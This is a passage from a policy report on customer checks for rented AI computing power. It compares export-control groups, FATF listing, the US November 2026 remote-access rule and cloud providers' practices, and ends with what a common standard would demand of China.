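Withholding chips also puts little pressure on a country that makes its own, such as China, and even less on the United States, which designs most of the world's advanced chips. Belfield adds that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better algorithms or training across many small sites meant that developers no longer needed huge clusters.

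Trager and colleagues' import ban would affect some of these countries, since a chip-making country may still want to sell AI services abroad. The ban would be hard to enforce, as they acknowledge, because software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer can't tell whether engineers designed a car with the help of a model from an uncertified country. Companies can also use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained weights, without importing anything that customs would see.

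FATF has had limited success with powerful countries too. It grey-listed two of its own members, Türkiye and South Africa, and both made the changes it wanted. But when it reviewed its procedures before the 2022 reforms, members rejected a lower threshold for closer scrutiny that might have put more large economies on the list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, reaffirmed the suspension in June 2025 (FATF 2025) and has not lifted it, but Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia have failed. FATF decides by consensus, so a country can usually avoid being listed if a few members support it.

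In 2016, FATF graded the United States "non-compliant" for its rules on company ownership. It placed the country in enhanced follow-up rather than on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the grade in 2024. Egan and Heim had counted on that law to help cloud companies identify who owns shell companies, but the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law in March 2025.

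## What export-control groups show about coordinated screening

When a provider in one country refuses a customer, the customer can try a provider in another country, which may not know about the refusal. Governments that license exports of weapons-related goods have had the same problem for decades. Most of the main exporting countries belong to at least one of four informal groups, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods and warn each other about buyers they have refused. The groups are not based on treaties and, unlike FATF, they don't send experts to check whether members enforce the rules.

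| Group | Began | What its lists cover | Members | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear material and equipment, and civilian goods useful for nuclear weapons | 48 | Member | Member since 2004 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, germs and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons | 42 and the EU | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | 1987 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | 35 | Member | Outside |
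| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional weapons, and civilian goods with military uses, including computers and chips | 42 | Member | Outside |

### The Cold War committee

The forerunner of these groups was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell something on the embargo list had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists the approved requests for computers in a separate table. According to the US National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to adopt a no-exceptions policy after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

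CoCom could be this strict because its members agreed on who the enemy was. They dissolved it in March 1994, after the Cold War ended. By then, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, governments were trying to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. Russia became a founding member of CoCom's successor.

The new group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, kept a common list but gave up the veto over individual sales. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), each government alone decides whether to allow a sale. The other three groups also leave the decision to national governments, and a compute scheme would probably have to do the same.

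### How governments share a refusal

Suppose Japan tells a provider in Osaka to refuse an order for 10,000 chips because the customer forged a document to hide its parent company. If cloud orders worked like exports of sensitive goods, Japan would then notify the other members. Wassenaar members do this case by case for the more sensitive items on their list, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. For the rest of the list, they send combined figures twice a year. The contents of a notice would carry over to compute fairly easily:

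| In a Wassenaar notice for a sensitive item | In a notice about a cloud customer |
|---|---|
| Country that refused the licence | Country that refused the order |
| Item and number of units | Type of chip, number of chips and length of rental |
| Consignee and any agents, with addresses | Customer and any reseller |
| Final user | Final user and ultimate parent |
| Stated use | Stated purpose |
| Reason for refusal | Reason for refusal |

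The customer next tries a provider in Ireland. Under the Wassenaar rules, the Irish government could approve the order without asking anyone. It would only have to tell the other members, again within 60 days, that it had approved a deal essentially identical to one that Japan had refused in the past three years.

The Australia Group is stricter. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) include a "no undercut" policy, under which Ireland would have to consult Japan before approving the order but could still approve it afterwards. In *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), published by the IAEA, the Nuclear Suppliers Group says it has a similar rule for civilian goods with nuclear uses.

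Consulting first suits compute much better, because a training run may end before a Wassenaar notice arrives. A developer with 20,000 of the example chips could finish four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, one after another, in the 60 days Japan would be allowed for sending its first notice. Governments would need to share refusals of cloud customers within a day or two.

Countries that coordinate screening would also have to decide when two orders count as the same. The Australia Group compares the type of product and the consignee, and its definition doesn't mention quantity. Under that definition, a customer refused 10,000 chips by Japan couldn't avoid the rule by asking Ireland for 5,000, but it could order through a new subsidiary, which would be a different consignee. A definition for compute should refer to the customer's ultimate parent instead of the consignee.

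Wassenaar notices cover only sales to countries outside the group. If the customer in this example were an Irish company, Japan would have nothing to report, because both countries are members. For compute, governments would have to send notices about companies in each other's countries. This would be more awkward diplomatically, because Japan would be warning dozens of governments about a company that Ireland might consider respectable.

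Another gap concerns catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, an exporter needs permission to sell an unlisted item if its government warns that the buyer may want it for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must tell the government. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* contain nearly the same rule for missiles, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted one in 2004.

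A control based on purpose suits compute because the same cluster can train a weather model or help to design a weapon. But the Australia Group's no-undercut policy does not apply to refusals under these "catch-all" controls, which members are only encouraged to share. A government that refused a cloud customer would nearly always do so because of who the customer was or what it wanted to do, so the policy might miss most of the refusals that matter if governments copied it unchanged.

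Cloud providers also turn customers away for ordinary commercial reasons. Governments should pass on to each other only refusals they have examined themselves, or a start-up with a poor credit record could be shut out in dozens of countries. Under the Australia Group's rules, a refusal can expire or the government that issued it can withdraw it, and a compute scheme would need the same provisions. The group also expects members to have a notification system "protecting commercial confidentiality", according to its membership criteria.

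The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks its members to be especially restrained with their most sensitive exports to a state if more than one member has refused sales to organisations there. A compute group could likewise treat several refusals as a warning about a country and look more closely at that country's providers, without waiting years for a full review.

Coordinated screening does not need a large agency. According to the IAEA document, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal secretariat or general budget. The United States runs its information-sharing system, Japan distributes its documents, and Germany hosts its website. Governments could start sharing information about refused cloud customers long before they agree on who should hold reports of training runs.

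### Why rented chips escape rules for shipped goods

Export rules were not written for cases like a customer in Shenzhen renting a cluster in Johor, where the chips stay in Malaysia. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) define technology as the information, such as blueprints or training, that someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. Under this definition, a provider that only lets the customer use its chips probably isn't transferring technology, although an engineer who taught the customer to build them would be.

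The usual export safeguards don't help much either. Under the same guidelines, a supplier should obtain a statement of what the buyer will use the goods for and where. If the buyer's country doesn't follow the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain a promise that the goods won't go to a third country without the supplier's consent. A data centre in Johor could give the right address and keep every chip there, yet rent all the chips to the customer in Shenzhen. A data centre would have to name its large customers in the statement and update it whenever they changed.

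In 2009 the US Commerce Department advised that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export. Its remote-access rule of November 2026 works around this by putting conditions on the export of the chips themselves. EU and British law treat sending controlled software or technology abroad electronically as an export, and Japan licenses the supply of controlled technology to foreigners. None of these three jurisdictions appears to require an export licence to rent out a chip that stays where it is.

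These governments could copy the American approach, but like a chip ban, it would not cover chips already installed in their own countries. A law requiring customer checks regulates the rental of computing power, so it applies wherever the chips came from. Compute regulators can therefore learn more from export-control groups' methods of cooperation than from their legal definitions.

### Consensus, and ways around it

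Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must all agree before adding an item to the list, which has often been impossible since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, reports that a Russian veto prevented several additions. The group still made smaller changes. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, and the removal of some underwater lights.

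New members also need the consent of every existing member. Russia has kept Montenegro out, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, and China would need the United States to agree. While China remains outside, a customer refused by a Wassenaar member can go to a Chinese supplier that has received no notice of the refusal. Admitting China would close this gap, but Beijing would then receive the notices, as Russia already does, and learn which buyers other governments distrust.

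The Australia Group, the only one of the four export-control groups without Russia, offers some evidence of how a group of like-minded countries would perform. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) finds that it has agreed changes to its lists more consistently than the other three. It has sometimes made them between meetings through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. But it has had no major reform in ten years, and observers who expected more from such similar countries have been disappointed. It meets at most twice a year, and a single objection can still block a change.

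Smaller groups also face more resentment from non-members. Brockmann notes that developing countries have renewed their criticism of all four groups, notably through three UN resolutions that China proposed on the peaceful use of technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges the complaint that it imposes requirements on countries that did not help write them.

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed excluding Russia from Wassenaar or carrying on without it. A Washington think tank called the idea "Wassenaar minus one", according to the trade-control journal WorldECR (2024). Governments have mostly carried on without Russia by writing the blocked controls into their own laws. In September 2024, the United States introduced controls on certain quantum-computing and chipmaking items, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. This may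 be the closest precedent for mutual recognition in compute, because the US government compared foreign rules with its own item by item to decide where the exception applied.

The EU followed in 2025, when the European Commission acted without international consensus for the first time since the invasion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission added some advanced computing chips to the EU's list, subject to two months of scrutiny by the Parliament and the member states (The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026)). Britain planned new controls on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment for early December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice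 to exporters 2026/24* (2026).

SIPRI notes that many of these controls began as proposals inside Wassenaar. Russia could stop the group from adopting them, but members had already discussed the technical details and could use that work at home. Governments could develop a customer check for compute the same way. A large group would draft the text, and the willing members would enact it. Their laws might diverge over time, and the largest exporter would still have to persuade the others to act. Chen and Tozzi argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2026) that the United States must still rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

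### Chips in return for conditions

The United States has also tried to set conditions for foreign data centres directly, including through its validated end-user programme, which has covered data centres since October 2024. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the US departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must all approve each operator. The operator must meet the security requirements, report to the US government and agree to on-site reviews. The host government may also have to give assurances.

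The MTCR has long used government assurances for its most sensitive items. Members may sell these only rarely, and only if the buyer's government makes a binding promise about their use and re-export. Such a promise is valuable for a data centre because the operator alone can't guarantee that American reviewers will get visas or that local law will let it show them its records. A government could also test customer checks during the same visit by comparing the customer files with the billing records. But the programme covers only operators that apply, and operators with something to hide are unlikely to apply.

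The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this approach to most of the world. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 18 allies and partners could receive advanced chips without a licence, while countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. The other countries faced the chip quotas described earlier, and the Commerce Department would refuse exports above them.

The rule also divided the validated end-user programme in two. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could obtain a single "universal" authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. Companies from other countries not under embargo could obtain only a "national" authorisation, which covered specified locations. A Malaysian cloud company would have needed separate approval for sites where an American competitor could build under its universal authorisation.

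Exporters were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced plans that month to rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and confirms that the department never enforced it.

The EU had perhaps the clearest grievance, because only ten of its 27 members were among the 18 favoured countries. Germany could have imported chips freely, while Poland would have faced a limit. In January 2025 the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

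Allies seem to have objected more to this ranking than to the security conditions. Poland applies the same EU export-control regulation and AI Act as Germany, yet it had no clear way to earn the same treatment under the rule. If governments tie chip access to customer checks, they will need to publish criteria that any country can meet and treat countries with the same law alike. Otherwise a provider in Warsaw could check its customers as thoroughly as one in Berlin and still have fewer chips to rent to them.

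## Standards set without a treaty: US export rules and multinational clouds

The US document that formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 also introduced something close to a worldwide customer check. A data-centre operator in Warsaw or Johor, even if it has never dealt with the US government, now has to know where its large customers' ultimate parents are headquartered, because that can determine whether it may use its American chips to serve them. The United States introduced this check without the agreement of any other government, which it did not need.

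### What the November 2026 rule requires

Under the main requirement, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a US licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to restricted companies. This applies to data centres in any country. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts indirect access, so supplying restricted companies through a reseller doesn't avoid the requirement. It decides each licence application case by case.

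Perkins Coie listed 22 embargoed countries in January 2025, including Russia and Iran but also Haiti, Iraq and Lebanon. China, which here includes Hong Kong, is by far the most commercially important of them.

The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Suppose an operator rents 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta to companies with Chinese parents. The Johor chips total about 7.9 million TPP and the Jakarta chips about 6.3 million, so neither site exceeds the limit alone. If the operator runs the two sites as one system, however, the total is about 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest, which suggests some will redesign their networks around the rule.

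The requirement can also apply long after a chip arrives. If a data centre bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents enough of them to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence for the new use, even if somebody else imported the chips. US export rules often don't cover a foreign-made product when American parts make up a small share of its value, but this requirement has no such exception, so assembling the hardware abroad doesn't avoid it.

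Data centres that were already serving restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that keep serving these customers without one will "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips could be worse than a fine for an operator that plans to replace its chips every few years.

An exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. The bureau reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips to recommend products and also use them to train a language model at night. The provider would probably have to rely on the retailer's written promise not to do so.

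The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. Of the rule's provisions, this one most resembles a know-your-customer law. When the department issued its separate 50 per cent ownership rule in 2025, a lobbyist for technology firms warned that American companies could end up "chasing ownership records", according to Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025).

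The bureau chose Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil for extra licensing because it considers them especially likely to be used to divert chips. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

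The Commerce Department also intends to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export-control system. It could also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List. These threats have a similar purpose to FATF's lists, but the rule's summary does not explain how much evasion a country would have to tolerate before being penalised, or how it could restore its standing.

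### From the buyer of the chip to its user

The United States developed this rule in stages, first restricting who could buy the chips and later who could use them.

| Date | Step | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 and 2014 | Commerce Department opinions | Treated renting out computing capacity as outside export controls |
| November 2023 | Licence requirement for chip sales | Covered companies with headquarters in China and other embargoed countries, including their subsidiaries abroad |
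| May 2025 | Announcement that the AI Diffusion Rule would go | Left some doubt about which earlier requirements still applied |
| January 2026 | Rule on H200-class chips | Allowed case-by-case sales to China, with customer checks as a condition |
| January 2026 | House vote on the Remote Access Security Act | Would give the department explicit power over remote access; not law |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on foreign subsidiaries | Confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied |
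| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Extended the headquarters test from buyers to large cloud customers |

The guidance of 31 May, which became widely known in June, confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy advanced chips without a licence. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the department's retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had made this unclear. But the guidance concerned companies that received the chips themselves, so the subsidiary could still rent the same chips from a nearby data centre. The November rule was written to stop such rentals above the 12 million limit.

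The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule on H200s lets American exporters apply to sell certain chips to China itself, provided each chip has a TPP below 21,000 and meets a limit on memory speed. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800. Among other conditions, the recipient must carry out "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A cloud company in Shenzhen might therefore have to check its customers under an American licence, although China has not agreed to a common standard.

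The validated end-user programme for data centres works similarly, because operators may have to hand over detailed information about their customers (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In each case, a company accepts the duty to check its customers as a condition of getting the chips.

### Does the department have the power?

The legal dispute dates back to 2009, when the department advised that renting out computing capacity is not an export, a view it repeated in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule considerably narrows this position but does not fully reverse it.

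The department's best argument is that it is still regulating chips. US export law has long allowed the department to attach conditions to what a buyer does with a product, and its regulations count a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. An operator in Johor can therefore "transfer" a chip without moving it, by starting to use it for restricted customers. The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

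Critics can answer that the customer receives only the results of calculations, as in 2009. They can also ask why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act if the department already had the power the bill would grant. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Baker McKenzie, it would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the department could control remote access to an item whose use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

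Supporters of the bill have a partial answer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, writes in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that existing controls do not "clearly reach" rented computing and that the bill would clarify the department's authority. The law firm Latham & Watkins also describes a gap that many people see. But clarifying a power does not prove that it was missing, and a court would probably give little weight to a text that only one chamber had passed.

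The bill has made little visible progress since January. congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* shows that the Senate referred it to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, and there is no sign of a Senate vote by early December. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists supporters of a Senate version, S. 3519, from both parties, including Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. IAPS thinks that version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

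The bill could still matter even though the rule is in force, because a rule about exported chips doesn't obviously cover a Chinese customer who rents chips in a Virginia data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describes the bill as covering some foreign access to computing in the United States and expects it to require more know-your-customer checks. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises cloud companies to prepare to verify customers and keep documents on individual transactions.

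The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion would be alarmed to learn that the department now thought they had broken the law.

The courts may not settle these questions soon. The 2018 Act exempts the department from much of the ordinary law on how agencies make rules and how judges review them. The department cited the Act when it issued the rule without prior notice or comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A company facing a penalty could argue in its defence that the rule goes beyond the Act, but a foreign data centre that needs next year's chips has little reason to contest the rule.

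The department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a rule from the bureau "that was not written by BIS". This unusual authorship makes it harder for a foreign government that wants an exception to know which American officials to approach.

### What the largest clouds ask of their customers

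The largest cloud companies could in principle spread a common customer check without any government's help. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had 29 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. If these three companies asked every large customer the same questions, they would cover about 62 per cent of that market.

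But those figures include ordinary websites and storage, so they don't reliably show who rents out the largest AI clusters. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had agreements for computing power with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud. Each of these providers knew who OpenAI was. Customer checks are most useful for little-known companies, which may not go to a hyperscaler first.

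Opening a basic cloud account takes little more than an email address, a phone number and a payment card. But new accounts generally can't order advanced AI chips in bulk, so customers who want them have to request a higher quota. That is a natural time for the provider to run a full check, though none of the three companies appears to publish a complete account of how it traces a large AI customer's owners.

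Cloud providers' standard terms rely heavily on the customer's word. Under Amazon's customer agreement, for instance, customers promise that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is subject to sanctions or on a list of restricted parties. An unlisted company in Shenzhen could make that promise truthfully. Under the November rule, the provider also has to find out that the company is in Shenzhen, so checking only against lists is no longer enough for large orders.

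The hyperscalers also do not use one procedure everywhere. In mainland China, local companies operate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud regions, and customers need separate accounts. In India, a 2022 order from the government's cyber-security agency requires cloud providers to record customers' validated names and addresses, their purpose in renting and their "ownership pattern", and to keep the records for at least five years. These requirements are closer to Egan and Heim's list than anything in US law. Amazon verifies customers who sign up with its Indian company, but it does not require the Indian check for renting in Ireland.

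A demanding national rule on customer checks can stay national instead of becoming the world standard, even when a provider has customers across the world. A company tends to adopt one country's rule everywhere when running two systems would cost more than running one. Customer checks, however, are easy to separate by country, since the provider knows which of its subsidiaries signed the contract.

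Under sanctions, a company may fear punishment in one country for serving a customer in another. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then cut off Nayara's email and other services in India, although India had no such sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A hyperscaler can therefore quickly extend the effect of one government's decision to another country, though a local court case may be enough to reverse it.

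### Smaller, Chinese and sovereign clouds

Smaller AI clouds have less money for compliance staff and more reason to accept a doubtful customer. At the low end of the market, some websites let strangers rent one another's spare machines by the hour and pay in cryptocurrency. These rentals are usually far below the 12 million TPP limit, so the US rule would rarely affect them.

Larger specialist clouds are easier to influence. Microsoft provided 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and a customer that important can write its own compliance terms into the contract. Larger specialists also depend on a steady supply of Nvidia chips. The November rule applies to the chips of a specialist cloud in Norway just as it does to Amazon's, even if the Norwegian company has never read Amazon's customer agreement.

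Chinese clouds are the clearest exception to American influence. Alibaba has only about 4 per cent of the world market, but it has data centres in several Asian and European countries. Because it is based in China, it needs a US licence to buy advanced American chips wherever it builds. It can use Chinese chips instead, in which case neither the US rule nor Amazon's terms determine what it asks its customers. If the American check becomes stricter, Alibaba may attract more customers by not applying it.

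Another difficulty is that some governments want "sovereign" clouds, which are designed to keep data, staff and control within one country or region. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and separate account and billing systems. This further divides any global procedure Amazon has, but the ultimate parent company is still in Seattle. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee the company would never hand French data to the US authorities.

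A European-owned provider such as OVHcloud has no American parent, but it may still use American chips. If it fills a data centre in France with Nvidia hardware, the November rule covers the site, and the provider has to check whether its customers have Chinese parent companies. Europe can therefore avoid a hyperscaler's terms much more easily than US export law. The headquarters test applies wherever the hardware is used, so it reaches further than any cloud company's own policy.

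The exemption for American companies in the five countries where extra licensing applies may also strengthen the hyperscalers. If it lasts, more computing there will probably move into American-owned data centers, where the US government can see and control it more easily.

### Speed without consent

The Commerce Department filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A negotiated standard is very unlikely to take effect that quickly. Monaco took almost four years to go from a bad FATF evaluation to a clean record, and international negotiations on customer checks for compute have not begun. A rule that covers most of the world's best chips within a week would clearly appeal to a government worried about who is training models this winter.

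A standard that rests on US export rules could also disappear as quickly as it was set. The US Commerce Department suspended its 50 per cent ownership rule within weeks of publishing it, as part of a trade truce with China. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the latest extension of that suspension to the same truce. The remote-access rule appeared as President Trump left for a summit with Xi Jinping, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens Beijing over technology before such meetings. China is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

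A data centre lasts for decades, and its lenders need to know the rules for at least several years. If the United States can concede its check in a trade deal, an operator in Johor might turn away its Chinese customers and learn a few months later that it didn't have to. Countries can also leave a treaty, but they usually have to give notice.

Other governments had little chance to influence the rule. Singapore, one of the five countries singled out, was still studying the details after it came out, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Foreign governments and companies can send comments until 19 January 2027, but by then the rule will have been in force for two months. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects it to reduce demand for AI computing across South-east Asia, perhaps most of all in Malaysia, according to Park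 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*, a South Korean report. Malaysia had announced only days earlier that it was considering its own law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, but such a law could now serve mainly to satisfy the US government.

The choice of test is also a problem for a common standard. The bureau's stated fears include weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but what the customer is doing matters only in the exception for recommender systems and, presumably, when officials consider a licence. A Chinese weather-forecasting company that rents 800 H100s can trigger the licence requirement, while a start-up with unknown plans and a parent in Dubai can rent 50,000 in Poland without triggering it. The start-up's cluster could do a training run more than 60 times as large in the same time.

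The headquarters test is defensible on practical grounds, because a provider can, with enough work, find out where a parent company is based but can't see whether a job is dangerous. The United States is also openly trying to keep computing power from China, so the rule deliberately targets nationality. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule, saying that advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The test is therefore reasonable as an export control, but it produces no list of large training runs and ignores most of the developers likely to do them.

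A rule imposed by one country can still become one that many countries accept. The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act of 2010 required banks around the world to report accounts held by Americans. A bank that refused would lose 30 per cent of certain payments from the United States, and some banks dropped their American customers. Foreign governments resented the law, but more than 100 of them made agreements to implement it. In 2014 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, built a common standard on the same idea, and more than 100 jurisdictions now exchange information about account holders.

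Compute rules could develop in a similar way. Data centres that collect ownership records for the US government could reuse them for other purposes, and governments could agree to add the size of each training run and to cover customers of every nationality. But the United States might stay outside such an agreement, as it did with tax. It never joined the common standard that its own law inspired, and it still receives more information from many of its partners than it sends back.

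## What a common standard would require of China

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou rents 10,000 chips from a cloud company in Shanghai for 90 days. To meet a common standard, the cloud company would have to find out who owns the start-up, report the training run, and let foreign experts check how well it did both. The Chinese authorities would have to send some of the records abroad. Chinese law already requires some of these steps and restricts others.

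### Who owns the customer

The Shanghai company already has to know who its customers are. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for internet access, domain names and many online services. The Counter-Terrorism Law of 2015 requires internet businesses to refuse customers who won't identify themselves. These duties cover domestic customers, whom the 2024 US proposal would not have required providers to verify, so China's basic identity requirements go further than those of the United States and most of its allies.

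Real-name registration generally covers only the customer's business licence and the person who signs for the company. China opened a register of company owners in November 2024 under its Measures for the Administration of Beneficial Owner Information. Companies must enter the individuals who own 25 per cent or more or who control the company in some other way, which is close to the test in the US proposal. Government bodies can consult the register, as can banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, but cloud providers apparently can't. For providers to trace owners through the register, regulators would have to give them access or require large customers to hand over their own entries.

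State-owned companies are a harder case because, under the same Measures, they enter their legal representative, usually the chairman or general manager, as their beneficial owner. A foreign government would learn a manager's name from this entry, but not which ministry, province or city controls the company. A common standard would need that information too.

### What FATF found

Foreign governments would also have to believe the entries, and China's record with FATF is the best available evidence on whether they would. China joined in 2007, according to FATF's *China*. After its first evaluation, it had to report on its progress at every plenary until October 2008, when FATF moved it to yearly reports. FATF later ended the yearly reports too, according to its *Follow-up Report to the Mutual Evaluation Report of China*.

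China did worse in its next evaluation. A team led by the International Monetary Fund visited in July 2018, and FATF adopted the team's report in February 2019. The assessors graded China's rules on company ownership "non-compliant" and its results in that area "low", one of four "low" grades it received across the 11 outcomes.

China's grades on the law improved over the next three years. The People's Bank of China's *FATF Releases Second Follow-up AML/CFT Report on China* mentions three upgrades in 2020 and four more in the second follow-up. In November 2022 FATF raised the grade for ownership rules to "partially compliant". China still had four "non-compliant" grades and remained in enhanced follow-up, according to FATF's *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* (2022).

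China may have come closer to the grey list than its standing in FATF suggests. FATF's 2020 summary, also titled *China's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing*, still counted 15 weak grades after the first three upgrades, so China must have started with 18. Under the 2024 procedures, 18 would trigger a referral for possible listing, but the older rules required 20 for a referral. A Chinese official held FATF's presidency for a year from July 2019, while China was in enhanced follow-up.

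This record is moderately encouraging. China let foreign assessors in, accepted embarrassing grades and changed its rules. But the ownership register opened more than six years after the assessors' visit, and the upgrades to China's grades reflect changes in the law rather than results. China's next full evaluation should show whether the register's entries are accurate. Until then, a provider in Osaka would be unwise to rely on them without asking for the underlying documents.

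### Counting the training run

China would need a new rule requiring reports of large training runs, because its existing rules require a filing too late. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a developer must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The Measures do not apply to developers who offer nothing to the public in China. The Hangzhou start-up could therefore finish a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP without filing anything until launch. If it only used the model internally, it might never have to file.

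The filing is also meant mainly to show officials where the training data came from and whether the model produces forbidden content. Officials could add a question about compute, but the developer would be the one answering it, and only once the model was ready.

Reporting by compute providers would fit better with China's plan to connect its public computing centres by 2028, with common standards and identifiers for their resources. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published the plan in May 2025 to help customers find spare capacity, not to supervise them. Still, a ministry that can identify each large cluster and its available chips has some of what it would need to collect reports. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 also call for closer monitoring of AI risks, which could provide a legal basis for requiring reports.

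### State and military users

China's three big telecom companies are state-owned and all run large clouds, so exempting every state-linked provider or customer would leave a large part of the country's computing power out of its reports. With no exemptions, China would have to tell foreigners about the People's Liberation Army's clusters, which it will not do. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers defence and some science and technology, so an employee who reported a military customer's chip-hours abroad could be committing a crime.

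A common standard could separate civilian sites from military ones, as China and the United States have both accepted for nuclear inspections. Each country has given the IAEA a list of civilian facilities that the agency may inspect, and neither has to open its weapons sites. China's agreement has been in force since 1989. For compute, China could list its commercial clouds, including the state-owned ones, and openly leave out sites that only the military uses.

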